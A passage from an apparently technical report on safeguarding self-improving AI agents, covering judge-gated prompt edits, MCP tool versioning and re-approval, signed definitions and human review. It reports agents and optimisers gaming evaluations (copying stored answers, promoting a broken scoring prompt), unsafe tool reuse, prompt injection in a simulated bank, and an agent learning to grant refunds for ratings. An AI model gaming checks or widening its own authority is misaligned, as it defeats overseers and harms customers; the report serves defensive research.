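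A live edit can affect many tasks without changing the average pass rate much. Three edits that passed the gate changed the outcomes of 24%, 28% and 24% of tasks, compared with 8% when nothing had changed. On average, that is 17 percentage points beyond normal variation. Of the affected outcomes, 18 improved and 20 got worse, so an overseer who watched only the pass rate would have noticed almost nothing.

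All of these experiments used prompt edits. Wang and Qi did not separately test their verdict on tool edits.

### Checks that a judge cannot overrule

A judge that performs well in a trial may do worse once an optimiser starts searching for edits the judge will approve. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of running such optimisers on contract analysis, legal compliance and code review. In an early prototype, an optimiser working on a prompt for rating code replaced the entire scoring guide with a placeholder. The model then returned text that the software couldn't read, so the software silently recorded a rating of 3 out of 5 for everything. These constant ratings happened to be closer to the human ratings than the original prompt's scores were, with an average error of 0.92 instead of 0.96, so the system promoted the broken prompt.

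Errors in the reference answers caused similar problems. A fault in the data pipeline labelled an agreement as compliant although it lacked required tax clauses. The agent correctly reported the missing clauses, the judge marked the report as wrong, and the optimiser deleted the tax rules from the agent's prompt.

Wahi still uses a language model to judge edits but no longer gives it the final decision. One model diagnoses failures, another drafts an edit, and a third judges the draft. None of them has tools or can apply anything. A coordinating program applies the edit only if it passes four fixed checks and the judge approves it. The checks limit how many examples an edit may add and how many instructions it may change. They also search for new text that tells the agent to read files, browse or run commands, and they confirm that the edited prompt still loads and still requires the same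 output format. If *M* is 1 when all the fixed checks pass and *T* is 1 when the judge approves, the program applies an edit only if

M × T = 1

and then keeps it only if the pass rate on the training cases does not fall. The judge can reject an edit that passes the fixed checks, but it can't rescue one that fails them.

In roughly fifty rounds, the system logged 13 rejections or reversals:

| Reason | Number |
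|---|---|
| Pass rate fell after the edit | 6 |
| Edit told the agent to use files or commands | 3 |
| Too many added examples | 2 |
| Scoring guide replaced by a placeholder | 1 |
| Agent passed an impossible test case | 1 |

The judge had approved all six edits that lowered the pass rate, one of which took it from 88.9% to 33.3%. The total slightly overstates the automatic catches because it includes the placeholder incident, and Wahi says elsewhere that only a human audit caught that incident. The two edits with too many examples reveal a different fault, a mismatch between the optimiser's instructions, which permitted three examples, and the check, which allowed one.

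The first impossible test case was accidental. Its reference answer required the agent to report an ordinary full stop as a serious violation, which no agent would do if it analysed the text honestly. Agents with file access scored 100% on 47 cases, including this one, because they had found and copied stored answers from earlier runs. Without file access, the same agent scored 68.1%. Wahi now plants impossible cases on purpose, so that a perfect score triggers an investigation.

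These checks apply to prompts, but the design would also suit tools. The schema comparison that Ameur and colleagues propose is another fixed check that a judge could not overrule. Both need care, because fixed checks catch only what someone wrote them to catch. Wahi notes, for example, that the search for instructions about files and commands matches known phrasings and would miss a new one.

### Unsafe tools that work

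A tool that works on one task can be unsafe to reuse on another. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) gave agents 25 pairs of similar tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless, such as unpacking an archive into a folder, and gave the agent a reason to write and save a tool. The second called for the same tool in a riskier situation, such as unpacking an archive whose file names might lead outside the folder. A model judged whether the second attempt was safe. Across eight models, the share of unsafe attempts ranged from 56% to 76% and averaged 65.5%. Some attempts were unsafe because the saved tool was flawed, and others because the agent skipped a check before using a sound tool.

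The agents were even less reliable with tools from outside. The researchers hid malicious code in copies of popular software projects and asked agents to turn the projects into tools. The most cautious of six models refused 7.28% of the time. When told to assess the project's safety first, it still refused only 69.0% of the time.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) repeated both experiments with 11 newer models. Unsafe reuse ranged from 24% to 56%, and the models accepted between 82% and 95% of the malicious projects. The reported rate of unsafe reuse before the agents began to evolve was zero, but this is a weak baseline because an agent with no saved tools can't reuse one. With a safety reminder, unsafe reuse fell from 56% to 16% for Gemini 3 Pro, stayed at 40% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and rose from 40% to 52% for Kimi K2. Small differences aren't meaningful because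 each model was tested on only 25 cases, so one case changes the rate by four percentage points.

Shao and colleagues suggest scanning each new tool for safety before saving it and having a model check it again whenever an agent reuses it, but they did not test this. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested a version for saved skills in *Practice Makes Unsafe*. Their agents saved skills while working through a mix of malicious and ordinary tasks, then got three ordinary tasks in a new session. One model reviewed each new skill for unsafe steps, and a second could delete or narrow those steps but not add any. When the agent searched for a skill, the software ranked the candidates by usefulness minus risk. On the agent they tested, the share of tasks in the new session that involved harm fell from 21.3% to 4.0%. The agent also completed fewer of these tasks, because some repairs removed useful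 steps. A variant that replayed harmless tasks before accepting a repair kept completion within 1.3 percentage points of the unprotected agent and reduced harm by 16 points.

Performance and safety often moved in opposite directions. Mao and colleagues tested 21 combinations of agent and learning method, and found that learning raised success on ordinary tasks in 15 of them and harm on malicious tasks in 17. In *SEABench* (2026), agents that had modified themselves had 1,105 safety failures in 3,435 attempts, compared with 833 in the same number of attempts for agents that had not. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* adds that selection can remove safety tools from an agent's library. For example, a tool that screens refunds for fraud could be dropped because it takes time and may never raise the score.

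### How a wider refund tool passes the tests

Suppose the retailer tests its agent on 100 past complaints, and the agent settles 80. Twelve fail because the customer's card has expired, and eight wait for an employee because they involve more than 200 dollars. The improvement program then adds `pay_to`, which lets the agent send the twelve customers' payments to other accounts, and the agent settles 92.

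| Gate | What happens to the `pay_to` edit |
|---|---|
| Benchmark score | The score rises from 80 to 92 |
| Replay, as in Tayebati and colleagues | The expired-card cases improve, and the protected cases need only the old calls |
| Judge and saved copy, as in Wang and Qi | The judge agrees with the reference on every case, and the old schema is on file |
| Fixed checks, as in Wahi | The edit is small, the tool still loads, and its output has the same format |

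All of these results can be correct, because every new payment in the test went to a customer who was owed money. To find out that the money can also go to anyone else, testers would have to include a message that tries to redirect a refund, and then check where the money went.

Checks often fail to verify the destination. In *Auditing Self-Evolution in Financial Agents*, Li and Zhu (2026) found that four of the 16 success checks in a widely used simulated bank were faulty. One accepted a payment of the right amount to the wrong recipient, and another accepted anything. They repaired three and dropped the fourth before running their own tests.

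Those tests included an agent that learned skills from harmless banking tasks and put each revision through a validation gate. Its success rate rose from 74.1% to 83.7%. When the researchers planted malicious instructions in the bank's data, the share of attacked sessions with unauthorised changes to an account also rose, from 58.3% to 68.5%. The agent's new skills called for looking through past transactions and files before acting, so it came across the planted text in 94.3% of sessions, up from 82.0%. Once it had read a planted instruction, it carried out the attacker's goal slightly less often than before (56.2% against 60.5%).

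Success, contact with planted text and unauthorised changes all rose in each of three independent repetitions. However, the experiment used only one model and one simulated bank. Another learning method raised success to 85.9% with almost no increase in unauthorised changes (59.5%). The agent's tools stayed the same throughout, so all the added harm came from how it used the authority it already had. With `pay_to`, the same planted instruction could also specify a new destination.

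The retailer could add attacks like these to its tests to measure how often they succeed against the current agent. That rate can change when the agent gets a new skill or model, as it did in the simulated bank. The result of comparing the schemas stays valid until someone edits the schema again.

A performance score can favour edits that give the agent more authority. The eight complaints above 200 dollars count as unsettled because a safeguard refers them to an employee. If the program raises the cap and exempts these refunds from sign-off, the agent settles all 100 complaints and gets the best possible score. Shao and colleagues saw an agent learn something similar from customer ratings. It behaved safely for about 50 rounds, then granted one unreasonable refund, received a high rating and began to treat refunds as a way to earn good ratings. The retailer could avoid rewarding wider authority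 by counting a correct referral to an employee as a success.

It could also save money by comparing the schemas before running any performance tests. In one of Wahi's runs, the fixed checks cost almost nothing. The models that diagnosed the problem, drafted the edit and judged it used about 15,000 tokens (the units of text a model processes), while testing the edit on 100 cases used about 45 million.

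## Versioning, pinning and renewed approval

An approval applies to one version of a tool. If the retailer approves `issue_refund` in March and the payment company updates it in May, the retailer needs a way to determine whether the March approval still holds. The simplest method is pinning. The retailer's software stores a cryptographic hash of the approved version, a short code that changes if anything in the file changes, and withdraws the approval when the current version's hash no longer matches. But pinning detects changes only in what was hashed, and an approval usually depends on more than one file.

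### What to version together

Suppose an employee approved the refund tool on the understanding that the agent can send up to 200 dollars to the customer's original card and that larger refunds wait for sign-off. That understanding depends on six parts of the system:

| Part | What the employee assumed | An edit that makes it false |
|---|---|---|
| Tool definition and input schema | The agent cannot choose where the money goes | The payment company adds `pay_to` |
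| Handler | Refunds go to the card that paid | The handler starts using the newest saved card |
| Data schema | The fraud rule can find the field it checks | An agent renames `under_review` |
| Ontology | Store credit counts as a refund | A program moves it to "promotion" |
| Approval rules | An employee signs off above 200 dollars | Someone raises the threshold to 500 |
| Permissions | The agent has no other way to pay customers | An administrator adds a payment tool |

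The retailer could put a hash or version number for each part into one record and attach the approval to that record. Not every change would need a new approval, but the retailer would always know which combination it had approved. Knowing this also matters for rollback, because restoring one part alone can produce a combination that nobody has reviewed. If the retailer has already rewritten its fraud rule to check `fraud_hold`, restoring the old data schema would disable the rule a second time.

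Existing designs record some of these parts. *PLAN — P56b Tool Definition Digest Binding (Q2 2026)* (2026), from an open-source project, stores hashes of the policy and the tool definition with each decision to allow or refuse a call. The approval record that Ameur and colleagues propose contains the server's identity, the tool's name, the arguments seen so far, the user's policy, and hashes of the input schema and of the client's labels for its arguments. Neither design covers the handler or the ontology. A retailer can hash a handler it runs itself, but if the handler runs on the payment company's machines, the retailer can record only the version number the company reports.

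More than one combination may also be in use at once. Ge and colleagues describe how Anthropic updated its research agent by running the old and new versions side by side, so that agents partway through a task could finish. During such an update, the log has to record which combination handled each call.

### When an approval lapses

At one extreme, an approval attached to a tool's name never lapses. At the other, a pin ends it after any change to the files it covers. Between these are the compatibility rule, which asks again only if some old calls would stop working, and the widening rule, which asks again only if the new schema allows values that the old one did not. They treat the same four edits differently:

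| Edit to the refund tool | Pin on the whole definition | Pin on the input schema | Compatibility rule | Widening rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded description | Asks | Keeps approval | Keeps approval | Keeps approval |
| Cap lowered from 200 dollars to 100 | Asks | Asks | Asks | Keeps approval |
| New optional `pay_to` | Asks | Asks | Keeps approval | Asks |
| Handler pays a different card | Keeps approval | Keeps approval | Keeps approval | Keeps approval |

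The compatibility rule makes sense if the aim is to keep software working. MCProspero's *RFC 001* (2026), a design for agents whose tool definitions are out of date, stops the model only for breaking changes. If a tool gains a new parameter and old calls still work, the model mentions at a natural pause that more capabilities are available. `pay_to` counts as a minor change by that standard.

Pinning requires someone to choose what to hash. The documentation of FastMCP, a framework for building MCP servers, leaves this choice to the developer and shows how to include the description in the hash. If the developer omits it, the pin won't detect a rewritten description.

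### The re-approval algorithm

Ameur and colleagues' version of the widening rule has nine lines. Suppose the retailer has approved a refund tool with an `order_id`, an `amount` of up to 200 dollars and an optional `currency` whose default is "USD", and that the schema rejects any other field. When the payment company publishes a new version, the retailer's software works through these steps:

| Line | Step | On the refund tool |
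|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ask if the server's identity has changed | The server reports a new name |
| 2 | Ask if the client has relabelled a known argument as harmless | An employee marks `order_id` harmless |
| 3 | Ask if the tool's own labels now indicate more risk | The supplier adds "can destroy data" |
| 4 | Stop and keep the approval if the schema is identical | Only the description has changed |
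| 5 | Ask if the old schema makes one argument depend on another, or refers to a definition the software can't find | The old schema required an approval code above 200 dollars |
| 6 | Take each place where a value can vary, except those labelled harmless | `order_id`, `amount`, `currency`, any new argument and undeclared fields |
| 7 | Ask if its structure has changed in a way that allows a new effective value | `pay_to` appears, `amount` becomes optional, or `currency` disappears |
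| 8 | Ask unless the checker confirms that the old schema allowed every value the new one allows | The cap rises to 500 dollars |
| 9 | Save the new schema as the approved one and add a signed entry to the log | The cap falls to 150 dollars and nothing else changes |

Suppose a release lowers the cap to 150 dollars and adds `pay_to`. The checks in the first three lines find nothing, line 4 detects that the schemas differ, and the old schema passes the check at line 5. At line 7 the software finds a new argument on a closed object and suspends the tool. The prototype then hides the tool from the model and refuses calls to it. If the next release drops `pay_to` and keeps the lower cap, it allows nothing beyond the approved schema, so the suspension ends without a new request for approval.

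Line 3 relies on labels written by the supplier, which clients should not trust under the MCP specification. This is safe here because a label can trigger a question but can't prevent one.

Because of line 9, if the payment company lowers the cap to 100 dollars and later restores it to 200, the increase triggers a question. The retailer once approved 200, but the software has since saved 100 as the approved cap. The retailer might find the question annoying, but it stops a supplier from bringing back an old power unnoticed.

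The check is usually fast. On the researchers' machine, an earlier version of the algorithm took a median of 22 milliseconds and a maximum of 10.5 seconds per changed tool. The prototype holds all calls while the check runs.

That earlier version, which conference reviewers had read, let through the 27 widenings because it lacked two of the conditions now in line 7. One of these conditions covers removed arguments, which caused 24 of the widenings. In the other three, the old schema accepted undeclared fields only of a certain type, and the update declared a field that allowed values outside that type. For example, the old schema might accept undeclared fields only if they are numbers, while the update declares `pay_to` as text.

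The researchers' audit of published servers could not have revealed the problem with removed arguments, because it had the same blind spot. The audit generated calls that a new schema accepted and tested them against the old one. After the blind spot was fixed, it tested 55,003 calls across 553 silently accepted changes and found no widening. The correction did not change the number of questions the default rule produced for real releases, so the fault was probably rare in practice.

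### What each rule costs and misses

Ameur and colleagues applied each rule to the same 565 pairs of successive releases and counted how often it would ask about a tool present in both:

| Rule | Requests for approval | What it lets through, besides changed handlers |
|---|---|---|
| Pin the whole definition | 2,004 | Nothing in the pinned text |
| Pin the input schema | 1,197 | New instructions in a description |
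| Ask unless the old schema accepts every call the new one does | 693 | New descriptions, and some changes to defaults |
| Widening rule, with no argument labelled harmless | 645 | New descriptions |
| Compatibility rule | 617 | New descriptions, and 412 compatible widenings |
| Widening rule, with labels guessed from argument names | 413 | New descriptions, and powerful arguments with innocent names |

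The releases also added 907 tools, and every rule asks about each of those.

Pinning the whole definition produces 807 more approval questions than pinning only the schema, all of them about changes to titles or descriptions. Whether these questions are worth asking depends on the threat. Most rewordings are harmless, but the model reads the description, so a malicious supplier can put an instruction in it. The widening rule does not cover descriptions, so a client that uses it needs a separate check for them.

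The two rules produce similar numbers of questions, 645 and 617, but mostly about different changes. The widening rule flags all 412 compatible widenings, which the compatibility rule accepts. The widening rule silently accepts 323 changes that broke old calls, all of which the compatibility rule flags. A broken call is a nuisance for the retailer, but it produces an error that someone will notice, whereas a new destination for refunds may produce no error. The widening rule produces about 5% more questions, but it flags the changes that matter more.

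These totals leave out one advantage of pinning. A supplier could lower the cap on refunds and rewrite the handler in the same release. The widening rule would accept this silently because the schema became stricter, while a pin would at least prompt someone to look at the release. But the employee would be asked about the lower cap, and might well approve it without learning of the new handler.

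The rule that ignores effective values triggers more approval requests than the widening rule, yet it accepted 22 changes for which the widening rule requires approval. The widening rule classified seven of these as widenings and could not classify the other 15. Guessing from argument names which arguments matter avoids the most approval requests but is risky. In a staged test, an update let a deployment tool act on more environments, and the name-based labels missed this change because `env` did not match any pattern for authority.

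Labels that a person has reviewed could reduce the number of questions with less risk. In the same test, the default rule triggered a question about a harmless `priority` argument until the client labelled the argument harmless. Of the 270 artificial changes that were not widenings, the default rule triggered questions for 123, and a pin triggered them for all 270.

The count also includes a separate request for each changed tool. When the mobile-automation server added the same two arguments to 37 tools, the retailer would have had 37 requests for one design decision. A client could group requests by release, which would reduce their number under any of these rules. The number also varied a lot by supplier. Over the 21 months, the widening rule would have produced 40 requests for the official servers and 605 for the 15 third-party ones.

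### What eight products do

To find out which rule existing products follow, the researchers built a server that changes a file-reading tool during a session. The change removes a restriction on which files the tool may read and adds a web address to which it can send data, while the name and description stay the same. As of 30 September 2026, they found:

| Product | Evidence | What happens when the schema widens |
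|---|---|---|
| MCP TypeScript SDK | Test and source code | No comparison; the new call goes through |
| MCP Python SDK | Test and source code | No comparison; the new call goes through |
| Vercel AI SDK | Test and source code | Silent by default; an optional check reports a change |
| VS Code | Source code | The approval survives, because it depends on the tool's name |
| Claude Code | Documentation | The tool list updates; permission rules match names |
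| Claude Desktop | Documentation | Could not be determined |
| Cursor | Documentation | Could not be determined |
| mcp-scan | Test and source code | No warning, because it hashes only the description |

None of the six products whose behaviour could be determined asked for approval again. The SDKs are kits for building clients, so developers could add a check, but the defaults don't include one. Version 0.4.6 of the scanner mcp-scan has since moved further from pinning by removing the hash of the description.

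Claude Code asks before connecting to an MCP server listed in a project's files, and a copied repository can't approve its own servers. But the approval covers the server, not a version of its tools, and Anthropic's guide to Claude Code says that servers can update their tools during a session without the user having to reconnect. VS Code's security guide warns that once a user trusts a project, its MCP servers can start without a separate prompt. The Vercel check compares a tool's description, title and input schema with a saved fingerprint. According to Vercel's *ai@7.0.19*, the application has to store the fingerprint and handle any difference.

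In the July 2026 specification of the Model Context Protocol, a tool definition has no field for a version, hash or signature, and clients are not required to renew an approval after a change. The list of changes for that revision includes no form of pinning. A server may offer different tools to callers with different credentials, so a client that compares two tool lists should fetch both with the same credentials.

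### Signed definitions

Signatures establish who wrote a tool definition, which hashes alone do not. *ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) proposes that suppliers sign each definition with a private key. The signature covers the tool's name, description, schemas, version number and required permissions. Any change requires a new version with a new signature. The scheme is mainly meant to prevent the "rug pull", in which a supplier wins approval for a harmless tool and then changes it.

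When an ETDI client receives a definition, it first verifies the signature and rejects the tool if that fails. It then compares the definition with the one the user approved:

| What the client finds | What it does |
|---|---|
| A tool it has not seen before | Asks for approval |
| A higher version number | Asks for approval |
| The same version number but different content | Records tampering and asks again |
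| A lower version number | Records a warning and leaves the decision to local policy |

In the last case, the paper's simplified code goes on to store the older version as approved unless the developer adds a rule against it. An old version can be genuine and still be more dangerous than a newer one, like the release of GitHub's server that created public repositories by default.

ETDI follows the strictest of the rules above, so on the releases in the study it would require renewed approval at least as often as a pin on the whole definition. It also has the same main weakness, because if the server's code changes but the definition doesn't, the signature stays the same and the client detects nothing wrong. Bhatt and colleagues illustrate the rug pull with a wallpaper tool whose supplier rewrites the server's code to upload financial documents without changing the version number. As a partial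 remedy, they suggest adding a hash of the interface between the tool and the service behind it. That would reveal a change in the format of requests to the payment company's internal service, but not a handler that sends the same requests with a different card.

ETDI has not become part of MCP. Developers can install it as a separate package, *Model Context Protocol Python SDK with ETDI Security*, but clients can check signatures only if suppliers have signed their tools. *Secure Tool Manifest and Digital Signing Solution* (Jamshidi, January 2026) describes a similar scheme that accepted nearly all valid executions in tests and consistently rejected invalid ones. *MCPS* (Sharif, 2026), an Internet-Draft that adds a security layer around MCP messages without changing the protocol, also includes signatures for tool definitions.

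A simpler proposal, SEP-1766, would require MCP servers to publish a hash for every tool. It was still open on 1 May 2026, according to MCP Hangar's *ADR-004* (2026), and the July revision did not include it. MCP Hangar's developers decided to build it into their gateway and require an administrator to approve each new hash. They rejected the easier option of automatically trusting the first version the gateway receives because that version might already be malicious.

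### Comparing inventories of an agent's powers

AgentRiskBOM, the inventory that Dutta and Moharir published in June 2026, is meant to show reviewers what an agent can now do, which they cannot learn from a changed hash. It is modelled on the software bill of materials, a list of the components in a program. Its entries include each tool's source, side effects and description hash, along with the agent's autonomy, memory and logs. When a company prepares a new release of an agent, a program compares the new inventory with the previous one and reports differences such as a new tool or a missing approval gate.

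The 33 test changes that the program identified correctly included expanding a permission, removing an approval gate and turning off a log. This was an easy test because each change altered a field with a fixed meaning, and the program compares exactly those fields. If refunds need approval in one inventory but not in the next, ordinary software can find the difference every time. The program did not have to interpret code or work out that a harmless-looking setting affected an approval. The test also measured only missed changes, not how often the program raises an alarm about a release that leaves the agent's authority unchanged. Dutta and Moharir claim only complete detection of changes that the inventory can represent.

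A harder test would be to change a running agent and check whether the next inventory reflected the change. Suppose the payment company adds `pay_to`. If the retailer generates its inventory from the live tool list, the hash of the tool's description may change, and a reviewer will at least know to look. If an employee fills in the inventory by hand, the inventory may stay the same.

Many agents also lack the records that such a comparison needs. Dutta and Moharir scored how well an investigator could reconstruct an incident, based on logs, control over prompt changes, hashes of tool descriptions and similar evidence. Coding agents scored highest, averaging 34.6 out of 100.

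### Reviewing an ontology on a branch

Ontologies can go through the same kind of review as program code. Palantir, a data-software company, sells a platform on which customers define types of objects, the links between them and the actions people can take. According to Palantir's *Branching the ontology*, an editor can create a separate version of the main ontology, called a branch, and change it without affecting anyone else. To put the changes into use, the editor opens a proposal, which Palantir's *Review ontology proposals* compares to a pull request, the usual way programmers submit code for review. Reviewers approve or reject each changed item as a separate task, and a changelog records who edited what and when.

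If the retailer used such a system, moving store credit to "promotion" would appear as a change for someone to review, but the reviewer would still have to know that the sign-off rule depended on the old category. Palantir's merge checks verify that a branch can be merged, for instance that it doesn't conflict with changes others have made to the main version. The retailer could use a branch to test the consequences by sending a 450-dollar credit through the approval software with the new ontology and checking whether the credit still waits for an employee's sign-off.

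Before merging an edit, the editor brings the latest main version into the branch. If both versions have changed the same item, the editor chooses one change or writes a third. Two edits to different items may merge without conflict, even if together they remove a safeguard. For example, one employee could move store credit out of "refund" while another deletes a separate limit on store credit because the refund rule seems to cover it.

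The strength of the review depends on settings. According to Palantir's *Global Branching application*, ontology items are protected by default, so changes to them need a proposal and an approval. But anyone who owns an item can turn off its protection, and some parts of an ontology, such as groups of types, can't be protected. If the retailer had defined "refund" as such a group, the edit could bypass the review.

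Reversing a merged change may take more work than making it. Palantir's *Ontology proposals [Legacy]* describes an older system, which the company is retiring, where merged proposals can't be reverted automatically and an editor has to undo their changes one by one. A retailer that relies on rollback would be safer saving the earlier ontology together with the rules and data schema in force at the time.

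By default, editors can often approve their own changes. Palantir's *Resource protection and project approval policies* explains that a contributor's existing permissions usually satisfy the default policy. With edit rights, the retailer's improvement program could therefore propose moving store credit and approve the move itself. To prevent this, a project's owner can set a stricter policy that names the eligible reviewers, requires a minimum number of approvals and bars contributors from approving their own work. The program must also lack owner rights, because an owner can change the policy, and the platform then re-evaluates open proposals under the new one.

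## Human review and legal change control

If the author of an edit can't approve it, the retailer must decide who should and what that person should see. For the refund tool, the obvious choice is the employee responsible for payments, who knows why refunds go only to the original card. An ontology edit, such as moving store credit to "promotion", is harder to assign, because the people who rely on the sign-off rule may work in a different department from the person who maintains the categories. The retailer would have to send the edit to the owner of every rule that uses the category, so it needs a list of those rules.

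The approver also needs to see the edit's effect. A diff of the refund schema shows one added line, `"pay_to": { "type": "string" }`. A more useful request would read: "The agent will be able to send refunds to any account. Until now it could send them only to the card used for the purchase." For the ontology edit, the retailer could run last month's requests through both versions of the ontology and report how many store credits would have skipped sign-off.

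### Reviewing everything

The simplest policy is to have a person approve every edit and every sensitive call. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of how well people do this. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

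Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most prompts with an automated classifier, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers worked in a test environment, where they may have been less careful than with their own files. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline was measured across different people. Still, Claude Code's ordinary users approve 97% of permission prompts, which suggests many of them aren't reading closely either.

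Developers who read their agents' code carefully skip these checks too. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully read most or all of the code their agents wrote. It was higher among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents (70%) than among the others (43%), and this gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. These are self-reports from a sample that does not represent developers in general.

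In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), practitioners said they had given up reviewing requests because of fatigue, time pressure or too much information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files, and found that weak user review had contributed to 105. In 80 reports, users had switched off the approval prompts. Poor descriptions also weaken review. In 31 reports, the prompt showed a command but not its effect. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains to run. An employee who approves a call to `issue_refund` also approves whatever the handler does.

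All this evidence concerns calls, mostly by coding agents, and edits to tools are much rarer. In Ameur and colleagues' sample, the widening rule would have produced about 1,550 requests over 21 months for 39 packages, including those for new tools. A coding agent can produce 50 requests in one session. Someone who gets a few requests a week might read them properly, although none of these studies tested that. The retailer should at least keep requests about edits separate from those for routine calls, where an employee is already clicking "approve".

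### Fewer and clearer requests

One reply to these results is that people review badly because they get too many requests and can't understand them. Anthropic's usage data offers some support. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests. A plan shows what the agent is trying to do, which makes it easier to judge. But users also reject plans because they prefer another approach, so the difference in rejection rates doesn't measure how well users spot danger.

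Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected diffs were less likely to approve four types of action without scrutiny, including destructive commands and changes to production settings. This may be because a diff gives the reviewer something concrete to check, or because cautious people may both read diffs and take more care over approvals.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested the effect of fewer requests more directly. In the experiment, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass, went beyond the assigned task. One group decided on every action, and a second decided only on those a model referred to them. The third wrote four standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never"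 for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

| | Approve every action | Model screens actions | Own standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Share of out-of-scope requests approved | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Share of out-of-scope actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |

People who wrote rules got fewer requests than people who reviewed every action, but they blocked less. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the day, and they approved two-thirds of the out-of-scope actions. After correction for multiple comparisons, the rules group differed statistically reliably from the group with no screening, but not from the model-screened group. Yan also recruited some participants for the rules group alone, which weakens the comparison. Eighteen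 requests in about eleven minutes may also be too few to tire anyone.

All three groups read the same descriptions, so Yan tested the effect of fewer requests, not of better descriptions. The case for better descriptions therefore rests on the weaker evidence from plans and diffs. The most useful result for the retailer may be that the 16 "never" rules blocked 31 out-of-scope actions without anyone having to pay attention at the time. A fixed rule against refunds to new accounts would not depend on an employee still reading carefully after many requests.

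### Review tiers computed from effects

L3M, the Amazon system in which agents write sealed programs, reduces the number of requests by working out which calls need review. Eisenach and colleagues assign each kind of access to one of four levels according to how far L3M can undo its effects:

| What L3M can undo | Tier |
|---|---|
| Nothing to undo, because the access only reads | Jail |
| Everything: L3M can restore what was there | Tame |
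| The agent's own state, though outsiders may have seen the effect | Feral |
| Nothing | Wild |

A tool that uses several kinds of access gets the level of the least reversible one. But if tokens limit the reach of every kind of access it uses, the tool counts as tame even when nobody can undo its effects. For example, fetching a web page is tame because a person has already named the permitted hosts, while running a shell command is wild. By default, L3M sends a call for review only if its effects are neither reversible nor limited by a token.

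L3M computes the tier from the tool's access, so an agent can't get a lower tier by describing its tool as harmless. A tool's declaration may rate it as less reversible than L3M calculates, but if the declaration rates it as more reversible, L3M does not start.

Suppose L3M had a token for refunds of up to 200 dollars to the original card. `issue_refund` and the batch tool that issues 500 refunds would then both be tame and run without review, although the retailer can't recover the money. The tier depends on whether a person has already approved the tool's reach, not on how much harm the tool could do within that reach. If `pay_to` required a second kind of access that no token limited, the tool would become wild and every call would go to review.

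L3M applies these tiers to calls. It treats writing a new program as an ordinary reversible file edit, so the agent can add a tool without asking anyone. People decide earlier, when they write the agent's grant, and later, if a call to the tool needs review and the models can't agree on it.

### The exchange between agent and reviewer

L3M sends a reviewed call to a second model before it involves a person:

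1. The reviewer, which has no tools, reads the call and the agent's stated reason. It answers "safe" or "wild" and may suggest a tame alternative.
2. The agent keeps the call, switches to another method or withdraws. A safe call that the agent keeps goes ahead.
3. If the agent keeps a call that the reviewer rated wild, it writes a defence and the reviewer judges again, by default once.
4. If they still disagree, a person sees the call, the agent's reason and the reviewer's verdict, and decides.

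L3M treats a missing or unreadable verdict as "wild". In unattended sessions, it rejects unresolved calls unless someone has chosen otherwise.

Eisenach and colleagues measured this on the same 37 command-line tasks as before, reviewing only shell calls. About 90% of the reviewed calls ended with a safe verdict. The agent switched to a tame tool in about 6% of cases and withdrew in 2%. A person would have been needed for 2.4% of reviewed calls. Each review added about 2.6 model calls and a median of 8.6 seconds, and the agents solved about as many tasks as without review.

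The figures show that the exchange rarely needs a person. They don't show whether it stops dangerous calls, because the experiment did not measure how many the reviewer missed. When the reviewer's first verdict was not "safe", about nine in ten second rounds ended in a safe verdict. Either the reviewer was too cautious at first or the agent was persuasive, and the results don't show which.

The agent also writes the reason that the reviewer and the person read. Eisenach and colleagues warn that this reason can omit where a value came from. A refund agent might write "the customer asked for payment to this account" without mentioning that the account number came from an unverified email. The retailer's software could use its own logs to show where the number came from, so the approver doesn't have to rely on the agent's explanation.

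### Separation of duties

L3M follows separation of duties, the security principle that whoever writes a change may not also authorise it. An agent can issue grants to its child agents but never to itself. Agents can propose improvements to the shared instructions that other agents start from, but only a person can publish them.

A person approves a build script in L3M by running a command that hashes the script, the files it literally includes and the other scripts it calls. L3M stores the hash where no agent session can write, and after any edit it refuses to run the script until a person approves it again. The agent also can't supply arguments to the script. Because the person has already approved everything that will run, L3M doesn't ask again each time. The retailer could handle approval of a refund handler on its own machines the same way, which would cover the code that a pin on the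 tool definition misses.

L3M also supports other separations but does not impose them. One agent can be allowed to build a program but not run it, while another can run it but not change it. A "quarantined reader" keeps strangers' text away from an agent with important permissions. A program gives the text to a temporary agent that has no access to files or the network, and the program accepts only "yes", "no" or "unclear" in reply. The retailer could use one to check whether a customer's message reports damage. An instruction hidden in the message could make the answer wrong, but it couldn't give the refund agent an account number or suggest a new tool.

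The principle also applies to tests and rules. L3M's developers have proved theorems about its code, and a change that makes a theorem false won't compile unless it also rewrites the theorem. Eisenach and colleagues therefore want someone other than the optimiser to control the specification and the evaluation criteria.

### What NanoClaw and GitLab gate

NanoClaw, a system that runs agents in containers, lets an agent request two kinds of change to its own environment: installing software packages and adding an MCP server. A person must approve each request. The agent can edit its memory and standing instructions, or install a package for a single session, without approval.

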